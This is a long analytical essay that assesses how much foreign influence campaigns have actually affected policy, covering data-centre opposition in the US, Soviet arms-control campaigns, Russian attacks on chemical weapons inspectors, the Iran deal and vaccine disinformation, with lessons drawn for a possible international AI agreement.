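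A covert campaign can deceive people with true statements. Suppose 20 accounts that appear to belong to county residents post that a new data centre will raise their bills. A resident might reasonably conclude that the neighbours have studied the issue and are worried. If one contractor in China wrote all 20 posts, the resident has learned nothing about the neighbours, even if the bills really will rise. The contractor OpenAI described worked this way, using real news stories and fake American personas. Alethea adds that one of the contractor's comic strips imitated the work of a Maryland news outlet, which also misled readers about who published it.

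This reply does not apply to RT or China Daily, which are overt. Much of Alethea's evidence is of that kind, so Richards's criticism holds for a large part of the catalogue. The OpenAI clusters are still deceptive, regardless of the quality of the journalism they linked to, but how much harm the deception did depends on whether people saw the posts.

### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's money trail

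The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), by Sam Lyman, is mostly about public statements and funding, and starts with state media. An October 2025 video from CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, blamed data centres for a spike in American energy prices, and RT promoted campaigns to ban them in Maine, New York, South Carolina and Oklahoma. Lyman contrasts this with Chinese government subsidies that cover up to half the energy costs of some data centres in China, and infers a plan to slow the United States down. The coverage and subsidies are real, but state media also dwell on a rival's problems when there is no such plan.

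Lyman also discusses Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits. In 2023 the New York Times reported that these groups shared staff and offices and kept closely to Chinese government positions. Singham told the newspaper that he took no instructions from any government. The network has funded CodePink, an anti-war organisation co-founded by Singham's wife, Jodie Evans. In January 2026 CodePink published an attack on American data centres that named two of Meta's sites and called for resistance to a "new Cold War on China".

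CodePink's article belongs to a covert influence campaign if a state directs the work. Otherwise, Americans are paying other Americans to say what they believe. Lyman points out that two outlets in the network published articles on related subjects on the same day. That suggests the outlets coordinate with each other, which they do little to hide, but it does not show whether Beijing is involved. Lyman leaves it to investigators to determine whether there is formal coordination and acknowledges that prosecutors have charged no group in the network under FARA.

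The remaining money comes from European philanthropists. Lyman writes that foundations tied to foreign donors, including the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss, have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, but that total covers every cause they support. The American Energy Institute reports a narrower figure of $39 million to 12 groups that oppose data centres. Neither figure shows how much of the money paid for work on data centres. One Wyss grant of $1.26 million went to the educational arm of a group that, with more than 230 other organisations, signed a letter calling for a national moratorium. Private donors like Wyss are not states, so their grants fall outside the definition, whatever their size.

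NPR found little direct evidence in the report of a campaign or its effects, and several groups named in the report denied any Chinese funding or involvement. The institute openly wants the United States to lead in computing. Lyman previously directed public policy at Riot Platforms, a cryptocurrency and AI infrastructure company, and was chief speechwriter to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who now handles the AI dialogue with China.

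### What Americans thought meanwhile

Opposition to data centres rose steeply during these months. The University of Pennsylvania survey interviewed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July and found 61 per cent opposed, up 12 points from February and March (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, August). *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (NationofChange, 2026) reports a longer series by Heatmap Pro, which asked registered voters the same question four times in a year.

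| When asked | Opposed, Heatmap Pro | Opposed, Annenberg |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | about 42% | not asked |
| February 2026 (Annenberg: February and March) | 51% | 49% |
| May 2026 | about 70% | not asked |
| June and July 2026 | not asked | 61% |
| August 2026 | about 75% | not asked |

Measured opposition depends heavily on the question. In March, Gallup found 71 per cent opposed but Annenberg found 49 per cent, probably because many of Annenberg's respondents took a neutral position. A Harvard and MIT poll that Axios cited in June found more supporters than opponents. Changes within a single polling series are better evidence, and opposition rose sharply in both Gallup's and Annenberg's.

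The timing makes the fake accounts an unlikely cause of the growing opposition. The posts that Linvill recovered all date from January and had almost no readers, while opposition in the Heatmap series grew by about 24 points between February and August. State media coverage continued throughout the first half of the year, but it amounted to about four mentions a day, many of them in outlets that few Americans read. The bills and building plans that local newspapers were covering are a more likely cause. A poll cannot rule out a hidden cause such as paid influencers, but officials who changed course gave domestic reasons. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, froze new data centres in August. He told Fox News that China was trying to influence the debate but had nothing to do with his decision, which he said came from listening to constituents.

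The Annenberg survey has a result more relevant to AI agreements. Opposition to local data centres jumped, but the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent, and Americans' expectations of AI's effect on the country barely moved. Views on data centres and AI are still partly connected. A survey in August by Public First and ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, found that Americans support data centres for online banking or video streaming but are much less supportive when the purpose is to train AI.

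### Which way the campaigns pushed

These campaigns encouraged opposition to building AI in the United States. None of the messages about data centres included a call for China to slow down too, so if the campaigns had succeeded, only the United States would have been held back. This is what we would expect under the rival's-gain view, but the evidence does not establish that the operators had a policy in mind beyond making an American industry look bad.

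None of the four investigations documents a foreign campaign against AI restrictions in general or against an AI treaty. The closest example is in Lyman's material on export controls, the American rules that stop companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China. Tricontinental, a research institute that Singham funds, has argued against such controls since 2021. Xue Lan, one of the two Chinese specialists on Sanders's panel, told CGTN in February 2025 that the controls had driven Chinese companies to innovate. Both made their arguments in public, about a measure that slows only China. A government could oppose export controls and still want an agreement that bound both countries.

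No campaign against a treaty is known, but this is weak evidence that no state would run one. Alethea and Graphika studied the argument over data centres, and OpenAI could see only operators who used ChatGPT. There was also no treaty text to attack. The Tech and Tariffs cartoons did include an accusation that would suit such a campaign, that the United States was seeking the power to write the rules for everyone else.

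## Soviet and Russian campaigns around arms control

The closest evidence on how foreign campaigns affect international agreements comes from arms control, where states have campaigned against one another's weapons, treaties and inspectors for decades. The Soviet campaigns of the late 1970s and early 1980s are the easiest to study because Western governments have declassified many of their papers, and historians can compare what Moscow did with what worried Western leaders at the time. These campaigns mostly tried to get NATO to give up new weapons while the Soviet Union went on building its own.

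### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb was a small nuclear warhead for short-range missiles and artillery. It killed mainly by radiation and caused less blast and heat than other nuclear weapons. NATO planners wanted it for use against Soviet tank columns in West Germany because it could disable the crews and spare more of the surrounding towns. Critics argued that commanders would be quicker to use a nuclear weapon that did less damage. Few people outside government had heard of it until the journalist Walter Pincus found its funding in the budget of an American energy agency. *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (van Dijk, 2015) and two declassified documents, the CIA's *Meeting with HPSCI Staffer Loch Johnson, 16 February 1978* (1978) and NATO's *Communist Involvement in Current Campaigns* (1982), show the order of events in 1977.

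| Date in 1977 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 June | Pincus reveals the weapon in the Washington Post |
| 12 July | An essay in the New York Times attacks it for killing people while preserving property |
| 21 July | Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, calls it a "perversion of thought" |
| 25 July | The weapon begins to dominate Soviet commentary on the world |
| 6–13 August | The World Peace Council, which the Soviet Communist Party directed, holds a "week of action" |
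| 19 August | Dutch communists launch the campaign "Stop the Neutron Bomb" |

The argument that the weapon killed people and spared property was already in American newspapers when Moscow began to amplify it on an enormous scale. In *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago*, Ferran describes a young man in Mississippi who put the argument to President Jimmy Carter on 21 July, and points out that it matched a Soviet talking point almost word for word. But Soviet commentary did not focus on the weapon until the following week, and an American reporter had asked President Kennedy much the same question in 1961.

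In September 1977 the CIA measured the scale of the Soviet campaign against the neutron bomb. American monitors logged more than 3,000 items of Soviet commentary a week, and for three weeks the weapon got more attention than any other topic. Front groups, which hid or played down their communist leadership, protested from Istanbul to Lima. The study counts what Moscow put out and describes what newspapers printed, but it cannot distinguish people whom Moscow persuaded from people who disliked the weapon for their own reasons. One respondent, whose name the agency blacked out, remarked that such criticism would appear in advanced countries "totally independent of Soviet influence". The study treats the remark as further proof of Soviet success. The agency also had a reason to make the Soviet campaign look impressive. It sent the study to a congressman whose subcommittee was examining the CIA's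 own dealings with the media, and an internal note said this would help "our cause".

The campaign reached the wider public most clearly in the Netherlands. The Dutch Communist Party at first refused to sign a joint appeal by 28 communist parties because its leader did not want to do Moscow's bidding. After a change of leadership, it set up an organising group under its own control and added well-known non-communists to make the group look politically diverse. More than 300 local groups followed the same pattern. Their petition gathered over 1.2 million signatures in a country of about 14 million people. According to a NATO report by a committee of the member states' security services, the party stayed in close contact with the Soviet and East German embassies and consulted Moscow before it held an international forum in Amsterdam in March 1978. The next day, 50,000 people marched in the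 city.

Carter meanwhile had to decide whether to produce the weapon. He wanted the European allies to commit first, since the warheads were for their defence. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, insisted that at least one other ally accept them too. By March 1978 officials had a compromise. The United States would announce production, but it would give up deployment if the Soviet Union gave up the SS-20, a new missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO's secretary-general would declare the alliance's support, and reluctant governments could stay silent.

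Carter rejected the compromise over the weekend of the Amsterdam march. On 7 April he announced that he was deferring production and would make the final decision later, taking into account how much restraint the Soviet Union showed (Carter, 1978, *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*).

How far the Soviet campaign caused this depends largely on its effect in the Netherlands, where it had its greatest success. Only the Netherlands and Belgium could have met Schmidt's condition, because they were the only militarily sensible places for the weapon outside West Germany. The Dutch defence minister resigned over the weapon, and on 8 March the Dutch parliament voted against producing it. Because allies had to act together, small countries had the kind of leverage that the two-thirds rule gives a few American senators.

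However, van Dijk found that officials in the Dutch defence and foreign ministries were writing mostly critical memos in July 1977, before the communists had organised anything. He found no evidence that Carter singled out the Dutch. Carter seems to have concluded that he would never find enough political support anywhere, and he had doubts of his own. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote that the president did not want the world to think of him "as an ogre". Van Dijk judges that the Soviet organisers contributed, but that the Western public's readiness to oppose the arms race mattered much more. Spohr Readman's *Germany and the politics of the neutron bomb, 1975-1979* (2010) similarly traces the West German controversy to a quarrel within the Social Democratic Party between Schmidt and Bahr.

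American officials later made much larger claims. In 1984 William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, credited the Soviets with getting Carter to reverse himself and put the cost at about $100 million, a figure Reagan had used in 1981. Neither man explained where it came from, and a former Soviet diplomat told Ferran that he doubted it. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, wrote more modestly that the campaign had probably shaped "to some extent" Carter's view that no ally wanted the weapon. His account fits the archives better. The Dutch ambassador reported in March 1978 that even in Moscow there was disappointment that the agitation had achieved so much less in West Germany and Belgium.

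The deferral did not bring the Soviet Union a lasting gain. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb* quoted a French newspaper's headline that Carter had given in to Brezhnev, and the embarrassment made it harder for him to back down again. According to ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, the episode made the administration more determined to deploy longer-range missiles in Europe. Reagan ordered production of the neutron bomb in 1981, though the weapons never went to Europe. The proposal to trade them for the SS-20 had lapsed by then, so the campaign may have unintentionally helped to prevent an arms-control bargain.

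### The campaign against NATO's missiles

On 12 December 1979, NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe starting in 1983, and offered in the meantime to negotiate limits on such missiles with the Soviet Union. The State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983) identified this deployment as the main target of "active measures", the Soviet term for influence work that included front groups, forgeries and secret agents.

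The Soviet Union began campaigning against new American missiles in Western Europe before NATO decided in December 1979 to deploy them. In February 1979 the World Peace Council set up a committee at a special session in East Berlin to plan an international mass campaign. Before the December meeting, the KGB told its officers in Denmark that NATO was certain to approve the missiles and that "a campaign must be conducted" to stop them. In November 1980 a communist-controlled group in West Germany gathered politicians, trade unionists and churchgoers at Krefeld, where they issued an appeal against the missiles. Its organisers claimed about a million signatures by the following August.

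The best-documented Soviet payment was small. According to NATO, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in Copenhagen secretly met a Danish author and arranged a newspaper appeal for a nuclear-free zone in northern Europe. The officer paid part of the cost and later gave the author considerable gifts. The writers and artists who signed the appeal did not know about the officer, whom Denmark expelled in 1981. The larger sums are estimates, such as that of an American official quoted in Time magazine, who thought the KGB might have spent $600 million on the peace movement by 1983. By contrast, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said the KGB and the Soviet embassy in London had little effective contact with British peace campaigners.

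The autumn demonstrations of 1981 were among the largest in post-war Europe, with about 240,000 people in Bonn and 300,000 in Amsterdam. NATO's security services did not think communists controlled the protests. In Bonn they found a small but very active communist group that helped organise the demonstration. They judged the main British group, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, to be neither communist nor a front. In Italy marchers shouted slogans against both superpowers.

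In Montreal that October, young communists held a peace forum on the same weekend as a protest by non-communists, and the forum drew a far smaller crowd. If Soviet backing had been what brought people out, the forum should have had the larger crowd. One weekend in one city is not conclusive, but the result fits the general pattern that front groups attracted large numbers mainly when many other organisations were already mobilising.

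The committee concluded that the campaign's success was "difficult to assess", though it was sure that communists had helped to turn latent opinion into an active movement. The committee was responsible for countering Soviet subversion and its report was secret, so it had little reason to play down the threat. This makes its uncertainty more persuasive than a public reassurance would have been.

Soviet archives have not settled how far Moscow drove Western peace movements. The historian Gerhard Wettig used records of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, to argue that Moscow was the driving force behind the West German movement. Nehring (2012) accepts that Wettig's archival evidence is unrivalled but objects that he treats the protests as the direct result of instructions from Moscow. The objection applies to most archival work on influence campaigns. An intelligence service's files record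 what it ordered, what it paid and what it reported to its superiors, and officials whose careers depend on results will claim success. In 1979, the Soviet ambassador to the Netherlands received an award for helping to awaken Dutch opposition to the neutron bomb. The award proves that Moscow was pleased, but a historian needs Dutch diaries, surveys or interviews to learn why a churchgoer there joined a march.

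The campaign failed to stop the missile deployment. In March 1983, West German voters gave a majority to parties that supported the deployment, and the parliament in Bonn approved it that November. The Dutch government postponed its decision until 1985, and the treaty that abolished the missiles was signed before any reached the Netherlands.

### The American freeze movement

The nuclear freeze movement asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons under a verified agreement. Its opponents pointed out that a freeze would have kept NATO's new missiles out of Europe while leaving the Soviet SS-20s in place.

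In October 1982, Reagan charged that people who wanted a weaker America were manipulating sincere protesters. He went further in November, telling reporters there was "no question" that foreign agents had helped to instigate the movement. The White House named among his sources Barron's Reader's Digest article, *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, which said communists had penetrated and distorted the movement "to an amazing degree". Another article from that autumn, *The KGB and the Nuclear Freeze*, predicted that FBI testimony to the House Intelligence Committee would embarrass anyone who denied the link.

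The testimony, which the committee published in December, supported a narrower claim. The FBI had evidence that the KGB was trying to influence the movement. The American affiliate of the World Peace Council had helped to organise a huge rally in New York that June. But the FBI said the KGB had not manipulated the movement significantly, and the committee's chairman, whom Siegel quotes, said Soviet agents had "no significant influence" on it. In March 1983 the FBI reported that the Soviets did not dominate or control the movement.

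Both sides then cited the same evidence. A congressman who released parts of the FBI report presented it as proof that the Soviet effort had succeeded. Within the White House, deGraffenreid (1983), in *Presidential Press Conference*, advised Reagan to say no more about the matter but, if he had to, to say that the committee's report supported his "careful and limited statement" that there was influence. But Reagan had claimed that foreign agents helped create the movement, which was neither careful nor limited. The dispute arose because people used "influence" to mean both the attempt and its result. Investigators had found an attempt, but nobody had shown that it changed the movement's size, demands or leaders.

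The freeze never became policy. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution supporting it in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, and the Senate rejected a similar one that October.

### Did the campaigns affect the INF Treaty?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, eliminated the missiles in dispute, including the SS-20s. The Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. By then Moscow wanted the treaty too, so no Soviet campaign tried to stop ratification. Any effect of the earlier campaigns must have come through the negotiations.

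The evidence that the campaign delayed an agreement comes from the Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky. In July 1982 he and his American counterpart, Paul Nitze, privately worked out a compromise on a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. Kvitsinsky later wrote that Moscow had no interest in compromise because it expected Western peace movements to force the Americans to give in. If he was right, the campaign mainly hurt the Soviet government, which overestimated its own influence and waited for concessions that never came. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the missiles began to arrive, and talks resumed only in March 1985. The campaign explains only part of the delay, however, because Washington had also rejected the compromise and the Soviet Union changed leaders three times between 1982 and 1985.

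Others credit the peace movement with helping the treaty. *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* argues that the movement clearly failed to stop the missiles but turned the West German public further towards peace. That made it easier for a conservative government in Bonn to accept a treaty that removed weapons it had fought to bring in. In 1981, partly to answer the protesters, Reagan had proposed to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles. If the protests helped, the credit goes to the whole movement, and the Soviet Union directed only a small part of it.

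The decisive change came from Gorbachev, who in February 1987 stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles wait for limits on Reagan's missile-defence programme. If the Soviet campaign had kept American missiles out of Europe, it would probably have prevented the treaty, because the Soviet Union would have had much less reason to destroy a larger number of its own. This argument rests on bargaining logic and can't be tested, and Gorbachev might have cut the SS-20s anyway to save money. On the available evidence, the covert campaign may have delayed the treaty a little and did not help it.

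### Attacks on the inspectors

Since 2018, Russia's campaigns have instead aimed to discredit the findings of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that verifies the treaty banning chemical weapons. No legislature was about to vote on a related measure.

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed, and blamed Russia. Researchers at King's College London counted 138 separate and often contradictory explanations of the poisoning on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in four weeks. Contradictions do not weaken such a campaign, because readers who conclude that nobody can know the truth stop relying on inspectors.

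The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the British identification on 12 April. The next day Dutch officials caught four officers of Russian military intelligence in a hotel car park beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. On 14 April Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical in the samples. The OPCW explained that it had put that chemical into a control sample to check the laboratories' accuracy.

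On 7 April 2018 an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed more than 40 people. Russia, Syria's ally, said that rescuers had staged the scene, and brought Syrian witnesses to The Hague to say there had been no chemical attack. In March 2019 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Two former inspectors then disputed the report, and leaked documents showed that one of them had doubted that the gas cylinders fell from the air. Russia gave him a platform at an informal meeting of the UN Security Council in January 2020.

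The inspectors' dissent was real, so Russia could amplify it without inventing anything. The OPCW replied that the two men had played limited parts in the investigation and lacked its later evidence. In January 2023, nearly five years after the attack, a separate OPCW team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders. Its investigation answered the dissenters' technical arguments, which calling them Russian tools would not have done.

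Russia's propaganda campaign did not disable the OPCW. In June 2018 its member states voted 82 to 24 to let it name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, a power it had lacked. Russia had used its Security Council veto the year before to end an earlier body that did this. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and in 2023 Russia failed to win a seat on the OPCW's executive council. But members used to settle most matters by consensus, and now they regularly vote in opposing blocs. It is unclear how much of this division the propaganda caused, since a government that protects an ally from investigation will divide the members even without a media campaign.

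Biological weapons were an easier target because the treaty that bans them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories there were developing biological weapons. The United States had funded Ukrainian laboratories since 2005, but to make their handling of dangerous germs safer. An American official's remark in the Senate that Ukraine had "biological research facilities" brought the claim renewed attention. Few recent Russian claims have spread so clearly beyond Russian channels. Chinese officials repeated it, as did Tucker Carlson, an American television host with millions of viewers.

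Russia also took the claim through the treaty's own procedures. The members met in September 2022 to consider it but did not agree on a conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The abstentions suggest that many governments found the evidence unconvincing but did not want to take sides. The UN's disarmament chief had said that the UN knew of no such weapons programme in Ukraine but had no mandate or capacity to investigate.

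Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had never agreed on a way to verify compliance, so the claim did not deprive the treaty of one. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The two Russian cases suggest that a treaty is harder to discredit when its inspectors can gather and publish their own evidence. An AI agreement without its own means of checking compliance would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, and nobody would be in a position to refute a false accusation of cheating.

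### Israel's open campaign against the Iran deal

It is hard to find out what a covert campaign did, or why leaders made their decisions when diplomacy was secret. Much of the Israeli government's campaign against the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is easier to trace, because Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ran it in public and the Senate voted afterwards. The deal limited Iran's nuclear programme and gave international inspectors access in exchange for relief from sanctions.

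Netanyahu addressed both houses of Congress in March 2015, during the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. The Republican speaker of the House had invited him without consulting the White House. Israel's ambassador lobbied legislators, and in August Netanyahu spoke to American Jewish groups by webcast. Part of the effort may have been covert. The Wall Street Journal reported that Israel had spied on the talks and passed details to members of Congress, but Israeli officials denied this. The pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC set up an organisation that reportedly planned to spend more than $20 million on advertising against the deal. AIPAC is an American organisation with American donors, so its spending was domestic lobbying unless the Israeli government directed it.

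Public opinion moved in the campaign's favour, with approval of the deal falling from 33 to 21 per cent between July and early September, according to the Pew Research Center. In the Senate, 58 members opposed the deal and 42 supported it. That was far less support than a treaty would have needed, but Obama had not submitted the deal as one. Under a law Congress passed that May, opponents could block the deal only by passing a resolution of disapproval, which needed 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and two thirds of each house to survive a veto. They fell two votes short of 60, and the deal went ahead.

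It is hard to say how many of the 58 votes against the deal Israel won. All 54 Republicans opposed the deal, as they opposed much of what Obama proposed, and four Democrats joined them. Netanyahu's speech, which more than 50 Democrats skipped, may have cost him votes by making the deal look like a contest between the parties. A foreign leader who openly sides with one party gives the other a reason to unite, a risk that a covert campaign avoids while it stays hidden.

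It is similarly hard to tell how much foreign influence contributed to the later US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal. On 30 April 2018 Netanyahu presented documents that Israeli agents had taken from an Iranian archive, and eight days later Donald Trump left the deal. Netanyahu afterwards told members of his party that Israel had persuaded Trump to do it. But Trump had promised during his 2016 campaign to leave, so Israel was pressing for something he already supported, and the leaders of France, Germany and Britain had openly lobbied him to stay without success.

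### SALT II, which failed without a hostile campaign

Domestic opponents can endanger an agreement without foreign help. Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which capped each side's long-range missiles and bombers, in June 1979. Moscow wanted the treaty ratified, and the opposition came from inside the United States. Its most effective critic was Nitze, later the negotiator in Geneva, who worked with a group of former officials called the Committee on the Present Danger. He argued that the treaty would leave the Soviet Union able to destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a first strike. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in a study of his career, he thought American superiority made the world more stable, although he doubted that American leaders would launch a first strike. He was also sure that Soviet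 gains endangered the American way of life.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended the SALT II treaty in November 1979 by 9 votes to 6, a sign that it would struggle to win the required two thirds of the full Senate. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to postpone the vote, and it never took place.

If Moscow had instead wanted SALT II to fail and had campaigned against it, the archives would now contain budgets, front groups and proud reports to the Politburo, and the campaign would look like an obvious cause of the treaty's collapse. Yet Paul Nitze's opposition and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan would have been enough without it. Similarly, a well-funded campaign against the neutron bomb did come before the result Moscow wanted, but that does not prove the campaign caused it.

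The Soviet Union's own conduct also undid some of its persuasion. NATO counted 40 statements on peace by the Soviet news agency TASS in the ten days to 27 October 1981, when a Soviet submarine ran aground on the Swedish coast, and four in the next ten days.

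## Campaigns around vaccines and the Pandemic Agreement

The effects of influence campaigns are easier to measure for vaccines than for the neutron bomb, where historians know what Moscow printed but can only guess how many Dutch readers it persuaded. Health services record who gets vaccinated, and social media companies record what their users saw. A new international safety agreement, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, also covers vaccines, and governments negotiated it while false claims about it circulated in many of their countries.

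### Russian accounts on both sides

A 2018 study by David Broniatowski of George Washington University and his colleagues made vaccines a standard example of Russian interference. They collected 1,793,690 tweets from July 2014 to September 2017 and compared average users with Russian trolls, whose operators posed as someone else, and with several kinds of bots, which are accounts run by software. Russian trolls tweeted about vaccination at a higher rate than average users, according to The Communication Initiative's *Weaponized Health Communication*, but they took both sides. The researchers read the tweets under #VaccinateUS, a hashtag belonging to the Internet Research Agency's accounts, and classed 43 per cent as favouring vaccination, 38 per cent as opposing it and 19 per cent as neutral. Many tweets tied vaccines to constitutional rights or to racial and economic inequality, or asked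 open questions that would keep an argument going.

The anti-vaccine slant came instead from accounts that spread malware and junk advertising. They shared anti-vaccine messages 75 per cent more often than average users, probably to attract clicks.

Broniatowski worried that Twitter made Americans look more divided over vaccines than they were. Most thought vaccines were safe, he said in George Washington University's *Research Finds Bots and Russian Trolls Influenced Vaccine Discussion on Twitter* (2018), but anyone looking at Twitter would have thought the question was wide open. The bots and trolls faked disagreement, whereas the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues fear would fake consensus. A treaty's opponents could use either method.

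The study measured what the accounts posted and not who read it, so its data do not support the word "influenced" in the university's title. The team found only about 250 vaccine tweets from the agency's accounts. Hardly anyone else used #VaccinateUS, which suggests that it never spread widely. The researchers also could not say exactly how many of the other tweets came from bots or trolls.

Adam Dunn of the University of Sydney and his colleagues later studied 53,188 active American Twitter users. They used the accounts each user followed to work out which of 21 million vaccine tweets that user could have seen between January 2017 and December 2019. The median user could have seen 757 tweets about vaccines, of which 27 were critical and none came from a bot. Three quarters of users could have seen 12 or fewer from bots. The team warned in Medical Xpress' *Influence of bots on spreading vaccine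 information not as big as you think* (2020) that counting only what bots and trolls post can make their material seem much more important than it is.

That result covers bots, but people ran most of the Internet Research Agency's accounts, so it does not show how many users saw the Russian tweets. It also does not reflect the experience of about 6 per cent of users. Most of the vaccine tweets they could have seen were critical of vaccines, and they were about four times as likely as the whole sample to retweet a bot.

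### Comparing countries

The largest claimed effect comes from *Social media and vaccine hesitancy* (Wilson and Wiysonge, 2020), which compared vaccination records from 166 countries with ratings of how often foreign governments spread false information on social media in each country. The ratings used a five-point scale from "never or almost never" to "extremely often". Each additional point was associated with a fall of two percentage points a year in average coverage and with 15 per cent more negative tweets about vaccines in the median country. A separate analysis of polls in 137 countries found that people were more likely to think vaccines unsafe where the public used social media to organise offline action.

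This correlation cannot show that the foreign campaigns caused the fall. A country with a weak government or a bitter political conflict may attract more foreign propaganda and also have clinics that run out of vaccine. The rating covers false information on any subject, and the experts who assign it may give a country a higher score because they have heard about its anti-vaccine movement. The estimate is also doubtful because of its size. If it were purely causal, a country that moved up one point and stayed there would lose about ten percentage points of coverage in five years. Worldwide coverage with basic childhood vaccines held at around 85 per cent in the 2010s, although gains in some countries could have hidden losses in others.

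A better test would track countries where a campaign suddenly started or stopped and compare them with similar countries where nothing changed. Later reviewers have still relied on the original result. *Media Exposure and Its Association With Vaccine Attitudes, Intentions, and Hesitancy*, a 2026 systematic review, repeats the figures and concludes that social media is highly vulnerable to outside manipulation, but notes some remaining risk of bias.

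In October 2020, Wilson and Wiysonge wanted governments to deal with foreign disinformation at its source. They had Russia in mind, and thought "diplomacy could produce a ceasefire of sorts" because anti-vaccine propaganda would kill civilians in Russia too (quoted by The Communication Initiative). The US military had by then been running its own anti-vaccine campaign for several months.

### The Pentagon's campaign against Sinovac

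Reuters uncovered that campaign in 2024, in an investigation that Interaksyon republished as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). It found at least 300 accounts on X that posed as Filipinos, almost all of them created in the summer of 2020. The accounts told readers not to trust Chinese masks, test kits or vaccines. The first vaccine to reach the Philippines would be a Chinese one, Sinovac. The military ran a second set of accounts that targeted Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East and amplified a disputed claim that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac said its vaccine had none, and many Islamic authorities held that Muslims could take vaccines containing it because they saved lives.

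The motive was rivalry with China. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," a senior officer told Reuters. Chinese officials had suggested without evidence that an American soldier brought the virus to Wuhan, and China was promising vaccines to poorer countries while the United States vaccinated its own people first. President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines asked Xi Jinping for early access to vaccines and, in the same speech, promised to stop challenging China in the South China Sea.

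At least six senior State Department officials opposed the campaign, but a secret 2019 order let commanders go ahead without the diplomats' approval. Facebook easily identified the fake accounts and complained in the summer of 2020. The Pentagon promised to stop spreading messages about COVID but continued. The Biden White House ordered an end to it in spring 2021, but Reuters found deceptive posts from that summer. A government's military can therefore work covertly against a policy that its diplomats support, so a president who wanted an AI agreement with Beijing would also have to check that the US military was not undermining it.

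It is unclear how much the campaign contributed to the Philippines' low vaccination rate. The fake accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million, and Duterte threatened to jail people who refused. Other factors may have kept the rate low. Sinovac had been available for only about three months, and the Philippines made no vaccines. Many Filipinos had also distrusted vaccines since the troubled introduction of a dengue vaccine in 2016, and distrusted China because of the South China Sea dispute.

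The health experts Reuters interviewed feared a different kind of harm, which comes when people discover a deception. In Pakistan, the CIA used a sham hepatitis vaccination programme as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Its exposure provoked attacks on health workers in an unrelated international polio campaign and contributed to the return of polio. The sham programme was espionage, not an influence campaign, but AI inspectors would face the same danger if a government used an inspection as cover for spying.

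### Fazze's offers to influencers

In 2021 a marketing agency called Fazze offered social media influencers money to attack the Pfizer and AstraZeneca vaccines. *Facebook bans firm behind COVID-19 vaccine smear campaign* (Klepper, 2021) reports that Fazze was registered in Britain, that its staff worked mainly from Russia, and that Facebook could not name the client. Facebook removed 65 Facebook accounts and 243 Instagram accounts.

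The operation mainly targeted India and Latin America and had two waves. In late 2020 the accounts spread a meme saying that the AstraZeneca vaccine would turn people into chimpanzees. About five months later they circulated what they said was a leaked AstraZeneca document and questioned the safety of Pfizer's vaccine. Operators first planted material on open sites such as Reddit and Medium, then used fake accounts to spread it. DW's *COVID-19* reports that Facebook's investigators called this method a "disinformation laundromat".

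Léo Grasset, a French YouTuber, received one of the offers. Fazze wanted a video of 45 to 60 seconds criticising the death rate of the Pfizer vaccine, asked him not to mention the payment and refused to identify its client. He declined and made the offer public. CBS News' *Facebook bans firm behind Pfizer, AstraZeneca vaccine smear campaign* reports that some other influencers posted the material, then deleted it when the press began to write about Fazze.

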